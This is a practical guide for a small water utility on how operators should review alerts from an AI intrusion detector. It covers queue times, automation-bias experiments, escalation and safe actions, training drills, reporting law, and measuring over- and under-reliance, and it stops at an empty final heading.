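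Sorting alerts by consequence shortens the wait for urgent ones without adding staff. Suppose two of the 12 alerts an hour concern equipment that could quickly cause harm, and the reviewer always takes these next. With 4.5-minute reviews, they wait about 5 minutes on average and the other ten wait about 48. The plant should sort by how much harm the affected equipment could cause and how soon, rather than by the AI's confidence score, which measures neither.

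Adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the average wait from 40 minutes to just over one, since both would rarely be busy at once, but few small utilities can afford a second reviewer at night. Raising fewer alerts is cheaper. Going from 12 alerts an hour to ten would cut the average wait with one reviewer to 13.5 minutes.

### Whether haste increases over-reliance

A reviewer with a long queue will try to work faster. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested how this affects the use of AI advice. In the study, 316 people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying sets of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half the participants saw timers, including one showing a recommended time of 60 seconds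 per puzzle. Over-reliance was defined as giving the AI's answer when it was not the best one.

| Working order | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer | Time per puzzle, no timer | Time per puzzle, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer shown first | 41% | 59% | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |

The timer clearly increased over-reliance among people who saw the AI's answer first. The increase was smaller and less certain among people who answered before seeing it. Under time pressure, answering first took 14 seconds longer and reduced over-reliance by 15 percentage points, but accuracy was about the same in both groups. For an operator, whether answering first is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to follow a wrong verdict than to lose a little time.

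In a separate experiment with 159 people, the timer appeared in alternate five-minute blocks. Participants who had worked against the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared. An operator may keep rushing for a while after a busy hour, although nobody has tested this in a control room.

Professionals showed a more mixed pattern. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI predictions. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The experts gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in about 7% of cases, with or without the countdown. There were only 19 of these reversals in each condition, too few to rule out a change in how often they happen. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with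 the countdown and 19 without it. Across all images, a measure of how far they moved towards the AI's estimate was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, where 1 means adopting the estimate completely.

A queue can make people rely more on an algorithm even when there is no countdown. In *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider had people recommend jokes to simulated customers who arrived at random during five-minute rounds. Participants were more willing to follow an algorithm's advice when the load was high. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports that the roughly 400 participants did not always work faster with the algorithm. If a plant buys a detector that makes recommendations, hoping to shorten its alert queue, its operators may therefore agree with the AI more often and work more slowly than the plant expected.

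### What extra time changes

Removing time pressure does not stop people from over-relying on AI. Shaw and Nave found in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that faulty AI advice lowered accuracy whether or not people were in a hurry. Extra time seems mainly to help people move away from whatever they considered first. Earlier experiments reviewed in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) fit this pattern. People who saw the AI's recommendation first were less likely to depart from it under time pressure. Those who had first decided for themselves were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they had more time.

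This complicates explanation-first working, because an operator who writes a reason, opens the verdict and then thinks for ten more minutes may drift towards the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found instead that people who took longer were more likely to keep their own correct answers, but also more likely to reject correct advice. The experiment did not set how long people took, so the extra time may reflect doubts they already had.

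How people use the time may matter more than how much they have. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, studied 398 people, most of whom wrote an essay with an AI assistant. One group could ask the assistant to write text only after stating a position and a supporting claim. Another group had to wait equally long, whatever they had written. Everyone then worked without help to find errors in eight AI-written passages. Compared with the waiting group, the group that had to write first finished checking sooner, found errors about as accurately, and was better at identifying the type of error. The researchers recruited the waiting group later instead of assigning people to it at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

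Su and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Zhi and colleagues, in which early access to a language model improved critical thinking under time pressure but could impair it when people had enough time. If a process leaves an operator only two minutes, requiring a written reason before showing the AI's output could do more harm than good.

In most of these experiments, participants already had all the available information, so more time could only help them reconsider the same facts. An operator can use the time to check the alert independently, which is a much better reason to allow a longer review.

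### Cut-offs, pauses and two-stage reviews

A hard cut-off ends every review after a set time. It stops one difficult alert from delaying the rest and ensures someone acts before the process safety time runs out. But a cut-off based only on the queue could end the review while the technician is still walking to the tank. A running countdown may also encourage the haste that increased over-reliance in the puzzle experiment. Showing a time of day, such as "decide by 02:44", might be better, but this is untested.

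A minimum pause prevents people from accepting a verdict too quickly. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its advice before they could decide. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the advice did not help people who trusted the AI too little.

Even short pauses can make waits much longer in a busy queue. Adding ten seconds to each 4-minute review raises the average wait from 16 minutes to about 21. A 30-second pause, as long as the one in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, would raise it to 40. The increase is smaller if operators would have spent that time thinking anyway. A plant could require the pause only when an operator is about to close an alert about dangerous equipment within seconds of opening it.

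In a two-stage review, the operator first spends two minutes on each alert, writing down what the detector observed, how soon it could cause harm, and whether a confirmed harmless cause, such as a work order with matching details, explains all of it. Only alerts without such a cause go on to the full routine, which includes the independent check.

If every alert gets a two-minute first look and one in six needs another ten minutes, the average review takes about 3.7 minutes. At 12 alerts an hour, reviews would take up 73% of one person's time, compared with 200% if every alert got a ten-minute review. If a second person handles the second stage, new alerts wait about 1.3 minutes for a first look, and the difficult ones wait about 5 more minutes for the second person.

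Two stages suit a busy site best, but in the first stage an operator under pressure may close an alert about a real attack because it resembles last week's maintenance. That mistake is hard to notice. The one-in-six proportion is also invented. If the operator can confirm a harmless cause for only half the alerts, the average review takes 7 minutes and one person cannot keep up. The plant then needs fewer alerts or more reviewers, and shortening the second stage would only hide the problem.

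### When time runs out

Some reviews will reach their limit without an answer. The plant should decide beforehand what happens then, and there are three reasonable options:

- **Hold.** The alert stays open, with a named person and a time for the next check. This is suitable only if waiting cannot cause serious harm.
- **Escalate.** The alert goes to a named person with the readings so far, and to a substitute if that person does not reply within a set time.
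- **Take a pre-agreed safe action.** The operator does something that process engineers have already judged acceptable whether or not the attack is real.

An alert should stay open until someone finishes reviewing it. If unreviewed alerts closed automatically, an intruder could hide an attack by filling the queue with harmless alerts and waiting for the alert about the attack to expire.

Escalation should also happen automatically, because people who have seen an AI's answer rarely admit to being unsure. In one 853-person experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with neither AI advice nor a monetary incentive declined to answer 35% of the time. With AI advice, the rate was 1%, or 7% when participants were paid for accuracy. An operator who has to press "unsure" to get help may guess instead.

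For the tank, the rule might be to escalate at 02:29 if nobody has confirmed the level, and to send someone to stop the pump if there is still no decision by 02:44. That person might not reach the switch until 02:59. If the valve to the town is still open, the water will have risen to about 3 metres by then. With the pump off, the level would fall by 2 centimetres a minute, reaching the normal restart level of 2 metres after 50 minutes, and the tank would be empty after two and a half hours. The safe action therefore prevents an overflow but leaves limited time to restart the pump by hand.

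Automatic escalation can move the queue to someone else. If 12 alerts arrive each hour and half expire, an on-call engineer gets six calls an hour and will soon stop answering promptly. Operators may also learn to let difficult alerts expire. A supervisor should count expired alerts separately from those that operators chose to escalate, because a rise in expired alerts is a sign that the routine is too long, there are too many alerts, or the checks are too hard to do at night.

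### Legal reporting deadlines

Laws on reporting cyber incidents set much longer periods, which are unrelated to how long a plant can safely wait. In the United States, a rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would require covered organisations to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The rule was not yet in force on 10 November 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. It had been under White House review since 1 October, a year after the legal deadline for finishing it. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for other organisations.

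Utilities may already have to report incidents to other authorities. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) notes that a single incident at a US utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. In the EU, the NIS2 directive, as adopted in 2022, requires an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. National laws implement the directive, so a utility has to check its own country's current rules.

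An unreviewed alert does not normally start these reporting deadlines running, because they depend on what the organisation believes or knows. The operator's notes may later help to establish when it came to believe or know it, so they should give the time of each reading and of the escalation. Someone with legal responsibility decides whether to report. At the water plant, the operator has until 02:44 to decide about the pump, even if the report is not due for three days.

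## Training operators to use the questions

An operator can memorise the six questions in a few minutes, but applying them to a misleading alert takes practice. Ordinary shifts provide little of it, because attacks are rare and operators often never learn whether they judged an alert correctly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions with a language model that sometimes argued for false answers. People who got no feedback on the true answers did not significantly adjust their reliance to how good the model was. When people were told that the model had been wrong four times in a row, reliance fell to about chance level only among those who were already very confident of their own answer. Training can at least provide the feedback, because the trainer chooses cases with known answers.

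### Practising with a system that fails

The most relevant evidence comes from a Berlin research group that used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. Participants can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and trend graphs before accepting it. This task resembles running a plant much more than choosing ingredients or solving puzzles does, although the participants were engineering students and the faults were not intrusions.

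Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, report results for 23 students. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail. For about half, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training. In the later test, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed another.

| Error in the test | Warning only | Warning plus missed faults in training |
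|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had experienced missed faults looked at more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14, but they did not check its diagnoses more thoroughly. In an earlier experiment by the same group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, people who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not look at more readings when there was no alarm. Training on false alerts alone would therefore probably not teach operators to look for attacks that the detector misses.

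The groups were small, so the percentages are rough, and the test took place on the same day as the training. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment with 88 students. Half of them got a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and everyone got one at the end. Only 2 of the 44 who had got the early one accepted the final one, compared with 9 of the other 44. In the groups that worked for two hours, the early failure lowered people's trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They kept checking thoroughly throughout, looking at 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among people who had not experienced a failure.

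People sometimes accepted a wrong diagnosis even after looking at the right readings. Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened all the data they needed to reject it, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) describes another experiment in which 18 of 42 people with an aid accepted a wrong diagnosis, 11 of them after opening all the necessary data. Thirteen of the 14 people who worked without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. People who caught the aid's error spent longer on each reading.

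A trainer who only notes that an operator opened the right screen would miss this problem. It may help to have operators write down what a reading should be if the AI is right, then the actual reading beside it, though none of these experiments tested this step. At the water tank, the operator might write "if the sensor is working, the float gauge should also show 1.9" before the technician reads out 2.3.

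The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects both experts and beginners, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people still accepted wrong diagnoses after experiencing a failure. A utility can reasonably hope that training will reduce errors, but should plan for some to remain.

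### A programme for a small utility

The programme below would take each operator about eight hours in the first year. It is a proposal based on the experiments above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

The first session lasts 90 minutes. The trainer follows one alert from the sensor to the screen, using the plant's own detector and recorded data. Operators see recordings of a jammed sensor and a falsified reading that get the same score, and a recording of an attack that raises no alert. The trainer tells them how many of last month's alerts were real and hands out a one-page list of things the detector has no data on, such as work orders and the float gauge.

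**Guided practice (two sessions of two hours).** Each operator works through 12 cases, six per session. The operator answers the first three questions, sees the AI's verdict and explanation, asks for any further checks, and decides what to do. The trainer gives the result of each check along with the time it would have taken, for example "six minutes later, the float gauge reads 2.3 metres". The cases should include at least these:

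| Case | Example at the water plant | What the operator practises |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alert | The screen shows a false level and the float gauge contradicts it | Escalating while keeping the tank safe |
| Benign trigger | A contractor's laptop updates a pump controller | Confirming the cause in detail before closing the alert |
| Wrong "not an attack", convincing explanation | The text blames a stuck sensor and cites two earlier failures, but the sensor's own display is changing | Checking a familiar cause |
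| Wrong "attack", convincing explanation | The text cites an unknown device at night, which is a replacement laptop listed on the work order | Rejecting a serious-sounding verdict |
| Attack with no alert | The level and inflow readings are both false but match | Comparing the gauge with the screen on a routine round |

Because recorded attacks are scarce, an engineer would have to simulate some by editing copies of old data, well away from the live system. If the 12 cases consist of three correct alerts, four benign triggers, three wrong verdicts (two of them "not an attack") and two missed attacks, seven involve an attack. The trainer should explain that attacks make up a far smaller share of cases at work, or operators may come to expect one behind every alert.

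Operators do ten-minute drills during their shifts, every two weeks for the first three months and monthly after that. The supervisor hands the operator one printed case, and the operator answers aloud and makes one real check, such as reading the float gauge. The supervisor picks a quiet period, labels everything as a drill, and stops if a process alarm sounds. When the case is an attack that the AI missed, the supervisor hands over an ordinary set of readings, because an alert would give the answer away. Drills should vary in type so that operators can't guess what comes next.

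Straight after each decision, the trainer tells the operator what really happened, which observation settled it, and whether the operator's reason was sound. The trainer comments on the reason separately because an operator, like many of the SOC analysts, can be right for a poor reason. The explanation should come from the trainer and not from the AI. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) summarises experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged nutrients in meals. People learned from a correct explanation that followed their own answer. But when they answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation with its explanation, they learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right.

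Trattner also proposes asking which change to the evidence would change the conclusion, a question people cannot answer by copying the AI's verdict. In the contractor's case, a trainer could ask which of these changes would turn the benign trigger into a suspected attack: the alert arrives two minutes later, the contractor gives a different network address, or the work takes place on a Tuesday. An operator who has merely accepted "not an attack" still has to work out that the address matters. Trattner predicts that such questions improve later unaided judgement because they make people check, but has tested the theory only in simulations.

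Operators' written answers can also be used to teach new staff. *Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests a similar practice for cybersecurity training labs, which would put the output of SHAP and LIME into auditable "rationale artifacts". At a plant, the record should also include the independent check.

### Teaching people when to rely on the AI

A short warning takes much less time than eight hours of practice. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,208 people, in which brief warnings reduced the AI's effect on attitudes and beliefs by 48%. Specific warnings worked no better than general ones. But making operators harder to persuade helps them only when the AI is wrong.

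Other evidence on warnings is less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, discusses an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and made estimates from images with AI advice. The review takes it as evidence that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior. It adds that making advice harder to use can change how much people rely on any of it, without helping them tell good advice from bad. The Berlin students had all been warned too, and 80% of those who had only a warning overlooked the first missed fault. An operator who learns from a course only that the AI is unreliable may dismiss the one correct alert.

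Teaching people the specific situations in which an AI goes wrong should be more useful, but the results are mixed. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and found that people who learned its weaknesses did not answer exam questions more accurately with its help. Similar teaching did help people classify images with another model. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues repeated the exam experiment with 20 people, but measured whether they could predict when the model would fail. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. However, everyone answered the same 20 questions before and after the teaching, and there was no untaught group for comparison, so familiarity with the questions may explain some of the gain.

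The teaching also made people worse at predicting failures in four subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. They seem to have applied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses to questions the descriptions did not fit. At a plant, an operator who has learned that the AI is often wrong during filter cleaning might dismiss a real attack that happens at that time.

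Stringham and colleagues suggest two measures for deciding which weaknesses are worth teaching:

coverage = wrong verdicts in this situation / all wrong verdicts

error ratio = wrong verdicts in this situation / right verdicts in this situation.

Suppose a plant establishes the true cause of 400 past alerts and finds that the AI's verdict was wrong in 40 of them:

| Situation | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
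|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter cleaning | 18 | 12 | 45% | 1.5 |
| Any alert at night | 24 | 126 | 60% | 0.19 |

"The AI is often wrong at night" covers more errors, but it would also make operators doubt 126 correct verdicts. The filter-cleaning pattern is more useful because the AI is wrong more often than right in that situation. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer in three, and say the right threshold depends on the stakes. A trainer should pair each weakness with a case in which the AI was right in the same situation.

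Practice with immediate feedback has better support. In the experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026), people repeatedly used an AI's confidence score to judge whether it was right, and found out after each judgment whether they were correct. They became more accurate and better at working out how reliable the scores were. Operators will see far fewer cases than participants in an experiment like this, so a dozen practice cases probably won't teach them to interpret a score precisely.

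Asking operators how much they trust the AI is not a reliable way to judge a course. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that much research measures trust with general questionnaires, although what matters is whether trust matches the system's actual performance. The students in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues regained their trust without reducing their checks, so a questionnaire would have misrepresented their behaviour.

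### How long the habit lasts and what carries over

Operators have to keep up the habit for years, and a two-hour experiment provides little evidence about whether they will. Trattner's review of training against false claims gives a rough idea of how quickly such effects fade. The effects of corrections, prompts and media-literacy training faded within weeks or months where researchers measured how long they lasted. Rules for assessing claims about medical treatments still helped people a year after they learned them from school lessons or a podcast. Memory researchers have also found that people retain knowledge longer when they use it at intervals.

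This favours short, repeated drills over one long course a year, but it does not establish the best interval for plant operators, so the schedule above is a starting guess. If operators begin to skip the independent check in monthly drills, the supervisor can return to drills every two weeks.

Skills also don't transfer automatically to a new detector. The students in Berlin didn't even transfer caution from the aid's alarms to its diagnoses. Trattner notes that people seldom realise without prompting that a rule they know applies to a new kind of case, although in one example people did use a statistical rule from one field in another. It therefore makes sense for operators to practise the same question on different equipment, for instance by finding independent checks for a tank, a chlorine pump and a pressure valve.

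The weaknesses operators learn to expect from one model may not apply to the next. On the same school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found one weakness worth teaching for GPT-4o and five for GPT-3.5. Operators may also not notice when a system gets better or worse. In the experiment reported in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people's trust did not follow the automation's changing reliability, even though they got immediate feedback on their own performance.

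After a model update, the trainer should run the stored practice cases through the new version and list the verdicts that changed. Operators then need a revised list of the model's weaknesses and a drill on a case the new version gets wrong. New equipment may require the same steps, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that changes to production processes can make a model less accurate. They also say vendors should disclose any sign that an AI system can give improper advice. A utility could also ask its vendor to announce model updates in advance. An update should affect the independent check less than any other part of the course, since a float gauge works the same way whichever model raised the alert.

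### Skill erosion

The agencies' December 2025 guidance warns that OT staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails or a system goes down. Staff may also misinterpret the AI's output and act wrongly on it, or not know how to troubleshoot an AI system that malfunctions. The guidance recommends training in the basics of AI and in threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker might get in and what they could do. It also recommends that operators ask for clear documentation of how the AI reaches its decisions.

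Some experimental evidence supports the first concern. In the 2012 paper's experiment on three types of aid, one aid also carried out repairs and controlled the affected equipment. When people had to work without it again, they were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range than they had been at the start. People whose aid left the control actions to them improved with practice. No group became worse at diagnosing faults. The experiment lasted only one session, so it didn't test the effects of years of use. Trattner cites an observational study in which doctors performed worse at colonoscopy after they had worked with AI. That study is closer to long-term use but is weaker evidence of cause and effect.

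These results suggest that a detector that only raises alerts threatens manual skills less than one that also operates equipment. Operators still need practice at running the pump by hand, because that is the safe action if they can't trust the screen. Four times a year, with an engineer present, an operator could control the tank for half an hour using only the float gauge and the pump's local switch. A few practice cases should also omit the AI's output, so that operators keep diagnosing faults without it.

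### Training operators and analysts together

The guidance also recommends collaboration between disciplines. Trainers can practice this by splitting the evidence in a case between an operator and an analyst. For the alert at 02:14, the operator gets the level trend, the work orders and the float gauge reading. The analyst gets the network log, which shows that the command to change the source of the level reading came from a computer that normally only reads data. Each writes down a reason, and then they talk by phone, as they would at night.

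The operator can explain why the flat level is suspicious, and the analyst can explain why a command from that computer is unusual. Afterwards they can revise the card of attack signs together, in words that both understand. They should also spend half an hour at the tank, because an analyst who has seen the float gauge will know to ask for a reading.

Some cases should make the operator and the analyst disagree. In one, the analyst might have convincing but mistaken grounds for calling the alert a false alarm, and the operator has to insist on the gauge reading. In another, the operator might blame the contractor when the network log shows that the contractor's laptop was disconnected. Writing reasons separately matters here because automation bias also affects teams, according to the 2010 review. Two people who start from the AI's verdict may only reassure each other.

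A small utility with an outside SOC could hold such a session by video call twice a year. The utility should write the sessions into the contract, since analysts who serve many customers are unlikely to find the time otherwise. If the SOC refuses, a neighbouring utility's security specialist could fill the analyst's role.

### Training duties in law

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closest to a general duty to train operators. Since February 2025, its Article 4 has required organisations that use AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that the staff who operate it have sufficient "AI literacy". The article does not prescribe a course, a test or a number of hours. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and national governments encourage AI literacy, so a utility should check the current text.

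The Act has a stricter rule for high-risk AI systems, whose users must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. These systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity, so an ordinary intrusion detector probably wouldn't count as high-risk, though one that also shut down pumps to prevent an overflow might.

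General cybersecurity laws may also require training. The EU's NIS2 directive, as adopted, requires managers of covered organisations to take cybersecurity training and the organisations to train their staff. In North America, the reliability standard CIP-004 requires cybersecurity training at least every 15 months for people with access to certain power-grid systems. None of these rules specifically requires operators to practise questioning an AI's verdict, and the agencies' guidance is voluntary.

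## Measuring whether trained operators check better

A utility that has given each operator eight hours of training will want to know whether it worked. Trust questionnaires and other measures that are easy to collect can mislead.

### Why confidence, satisfaction and accuracy mislead

The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, compared analysts working with and without an AI assistant. Its *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that those with the assistant were more accurate. Yet the two groups were similarly confident, with ratings between 3.6 and 3.7 on a four-point scale, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). Of the analysts who used the assistant, 94% had a more positive view of AI in security afterward, but that does not show they would have noticed a mistake by the assistant.

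In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and reached the same conclusion about ratings of trust and confidence. People can express high trust in a system just because it agrees with them. Busy staff may also ignore questionnaires. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues invited 11 analysts at a large organisation to rate a new explanation tool, and one replied.

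Overall accuracy is more objective but can hide the mistakes that matter. An operator who dismisses every alert can be right 99.9% of the time and still miss every real intrusion. The rate of agreement with the AI can also hide mistakes. If the AI is right about 80 of 100 alerts and an operator agrees with it 80 times, the operator may have accepted all 80 correct verdicts, or only 60 of them and all 20 wrong ones.

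### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

Two rates keep the different mistakes apart:

over-reliance rate = wrong AI verdicts accepted / all wrong AI verdicts

under-reliance rate = right AI verdicts rejected / all right AI verdicts.

A plant should calculate both separately for "attack" and "not an attack", because the mistakes have such different costs.

The over-reliance rate does not show whether the AI caused the mistake, because some operators would have made it without any advice. If operators give their own verdict first, a tester can count how often those who were right kept their verdict when the AI was wrong, and how often those who were wrong switched when the AI was right. Raees and Papangelis call these measures relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, and found them in nearly half the experiments. But asking for a first verdict may change how people check, so both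 groups in a comparison have to give one.

### Sensitivity and bias

Operators can lower their over-reliance rate simply by rejecting more verdicts of every kind. Signal detection theory separates this from real improvement. It measures sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong verdicts from right ones, and bias, the general leaning towards accepting or rejecting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI work. Write *H* for the share of wrong verdicts that the operator rejects and *F* for the share of right verdicts that the operator rejects. Then sensitivity (*d′*) and bias (*c*) are

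*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A *d′* of zero means the operator cannot tell right verdicts from wrong ones. A positive *c* means the operator leans towards accepting the AI's verdict.

Suppose operators review 20 wrong and 20 right verdicts before any training, after a short warning that the AI makes mistakes, or after practice with independent checks:

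| | Wrong verdicts rejected | Right verdicts rejected | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 40% | 20% | 70% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Warning only | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 20% | 40% | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Practice | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |

The warning halves over-reliance but doubles under-reliance and leaves sensitivity unchanged, so it has only made the operators more suspicious. If the utility measured only over-reliance, the warning would look like a success. After practice, the operators are better at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

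An operator who rejects all 20 wrong verdicts has an *H* of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the count and one to the total, giving 20.5 / 21, or about 98%. The tester should apply it to every operator's figures, including those that don't need it.

No single bias is right for every plant. An operator should reject a verdict if the evidence is at least *β* times as likely when the verdict is wrong as when it is right, where

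*β* = (share of verdicts that are right / share that are wrong) × (cost of rejecting a right verdict / cost of accepting a wrong one).

Each cost here includes the lost benefit of the correct decision. If the AI is right nine times in ten and accepting a wrong verdict costs nine times as much as rejecting a right one, *β* is 1. In a test where half the verdicts are wrong, the same costs give a *β* of 1/9, so operators who notice the higher error rate should reject verdicts on much weaker evidence. Bias in a test therefore poorly predicts bias on shift, though sensitivity should carry over better.

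*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) points out that a person should be readier to see a threat when a warning system has raised an alert than when it has not, so a change of bias in response to the AI isn't necessarily a mistake. It is worrying when it brings no gain in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI, with *c* lower by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the design. Accuracy did not differ significantly, so a test that recorded only accuracy would have missed the change in bias. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge had no effect on *c*. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the size of the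 effect is weak evidence of how large it would be among operators.

### Scoring reasons and time

Testers should score reasons separately from verdicts, as trainers do. In the Alliance's benchmark, the scorers used seven criteria and gave no partial credit, as Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) explains. For the water tank, five yes-or-no criteria might be enough:

- The answer describes the observation without calling it an attack.
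- It names a harmless cause that someone could confirm.
- It gives a check with a reading, a time and a place.
- The check does not depend on the detector's data.
- The conclusion follows from the answers.

Two people should score each answer without knowing who took the course. Unlike the reviewers in the study by Moosmann and colleagues, they should not mark a reason as failed just because the verdict was wrong. Otherwise, the score will partly repeat the accuracy figure.

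System logs can record how long a review takes without interrupting anyone. Nyre-Yu and colleagues used them to follow 2,834 alerts, of which analysts escalated 17. After analysts got the new tool, they opened an explanation in two of eight escalated cases. Those two cases stayed open for 52 and 1,396 minutes, so the average of 724 minutes is far from both. A plant should report the median and the share of reviews that missed the deadline for protecting the process. Logs don't record an operator's walk to the tank to read a gauge, so someone has to note when the reading came in.

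### Running a test with seeded alerts

Comparing operators before and after a course does not show that the course caused the change. They may have improved through experience, or the second set of alerts may have been easier. A comparison group addresses both problems. Few small utilities have enough operators for one, but several could run a test together. With 24 operators, the organisers could pick 12 at random to take the course before the test and train the other 12 afterwards. Both groups would use the same detector and screens.

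Each operator might review 24 seeded alerts over several sessions. The AI gives the right verdict on 16 and the wrong one on eight, split evenly between "attack" and "not an attack". Recordings from the Singapore water-treatment testbed are one source of attacks with known answers. Lohfink, Duque Anton and colleagues used them in *Security in Process* (2019) to build a display that helps people without security training tell true alerts from false ones. Alerts made from data from the operators' own plant are better for testing local knowledge.

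The wrong verdicts need believable explanations. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, took the explanation from a similar email with a correct verdict and made sure that no detail obviously clashed with the new email. At a plant, the explanation from a real case of a stuck sensor could accompany a falsified reading. The operator must also be able to discover the truth, so the tester needs to have an answer ready for someone who asks for the float gauge reading. Otherwise, the operator has to guess and the result depends on luck.

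A few more alerts should appear without any AI verdict, to show how often operators misjudge alerts without help. The order of alerts should be randomized for each operator, in case an early mistake by the AI affects how operators judge later alerts. A repeat test three months later needs new alerts of similar difficulty, because operators may remember the old ones.

Operators who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully. Seeding fake alerts among real ones avoids this problem, but an operator might stop a real pump in response to one. An engineer who knows which alerts are fake would have to be on hand to intervene before anyone touched equipment. For a small plant, a simulation is the safer choice.

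### How many seeded alerts are enough

Suppose operators catch all 30 wrong verdicts in a test. If their true miss rate were 10%, they would have a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of a perfect score. A perfect score therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 10%. In general, after *n* trials without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 / *n*.

To show a miss rate below 1%, operators would have to catch about 300 wrong verdicts in a row. If they missed one, they would have to review about 470. At ten minutes each, 300 reviews take 50 hours. The test also needs correct verdicts, or operators would learn to reject everything. If one verdict in three is wrong, as in the proposed test, operators would have to review 900 alerts, which would take 150 hours.

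Comparing two groups takes fewer alerts. A test needs roughly 80 wrong verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 40% to 20%. Twelve operators who each see eight wrong verdicts would supply 96. Each row in the table above had only 20, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

These numbers hold only if every decision is independent. Ten operators who all see the same 30 alerts do not provide 300 independent trials, because one unusually easy alert would help all ten. Decisions by the same operator also tend to be similar. The result covers only the kinds of mistake in the test, so catching 300 wrong verdicts about stuck sensors would not show whether operators can catch a wrong verdict about a falsified pump command.

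### Trials of AI-assisted alert review

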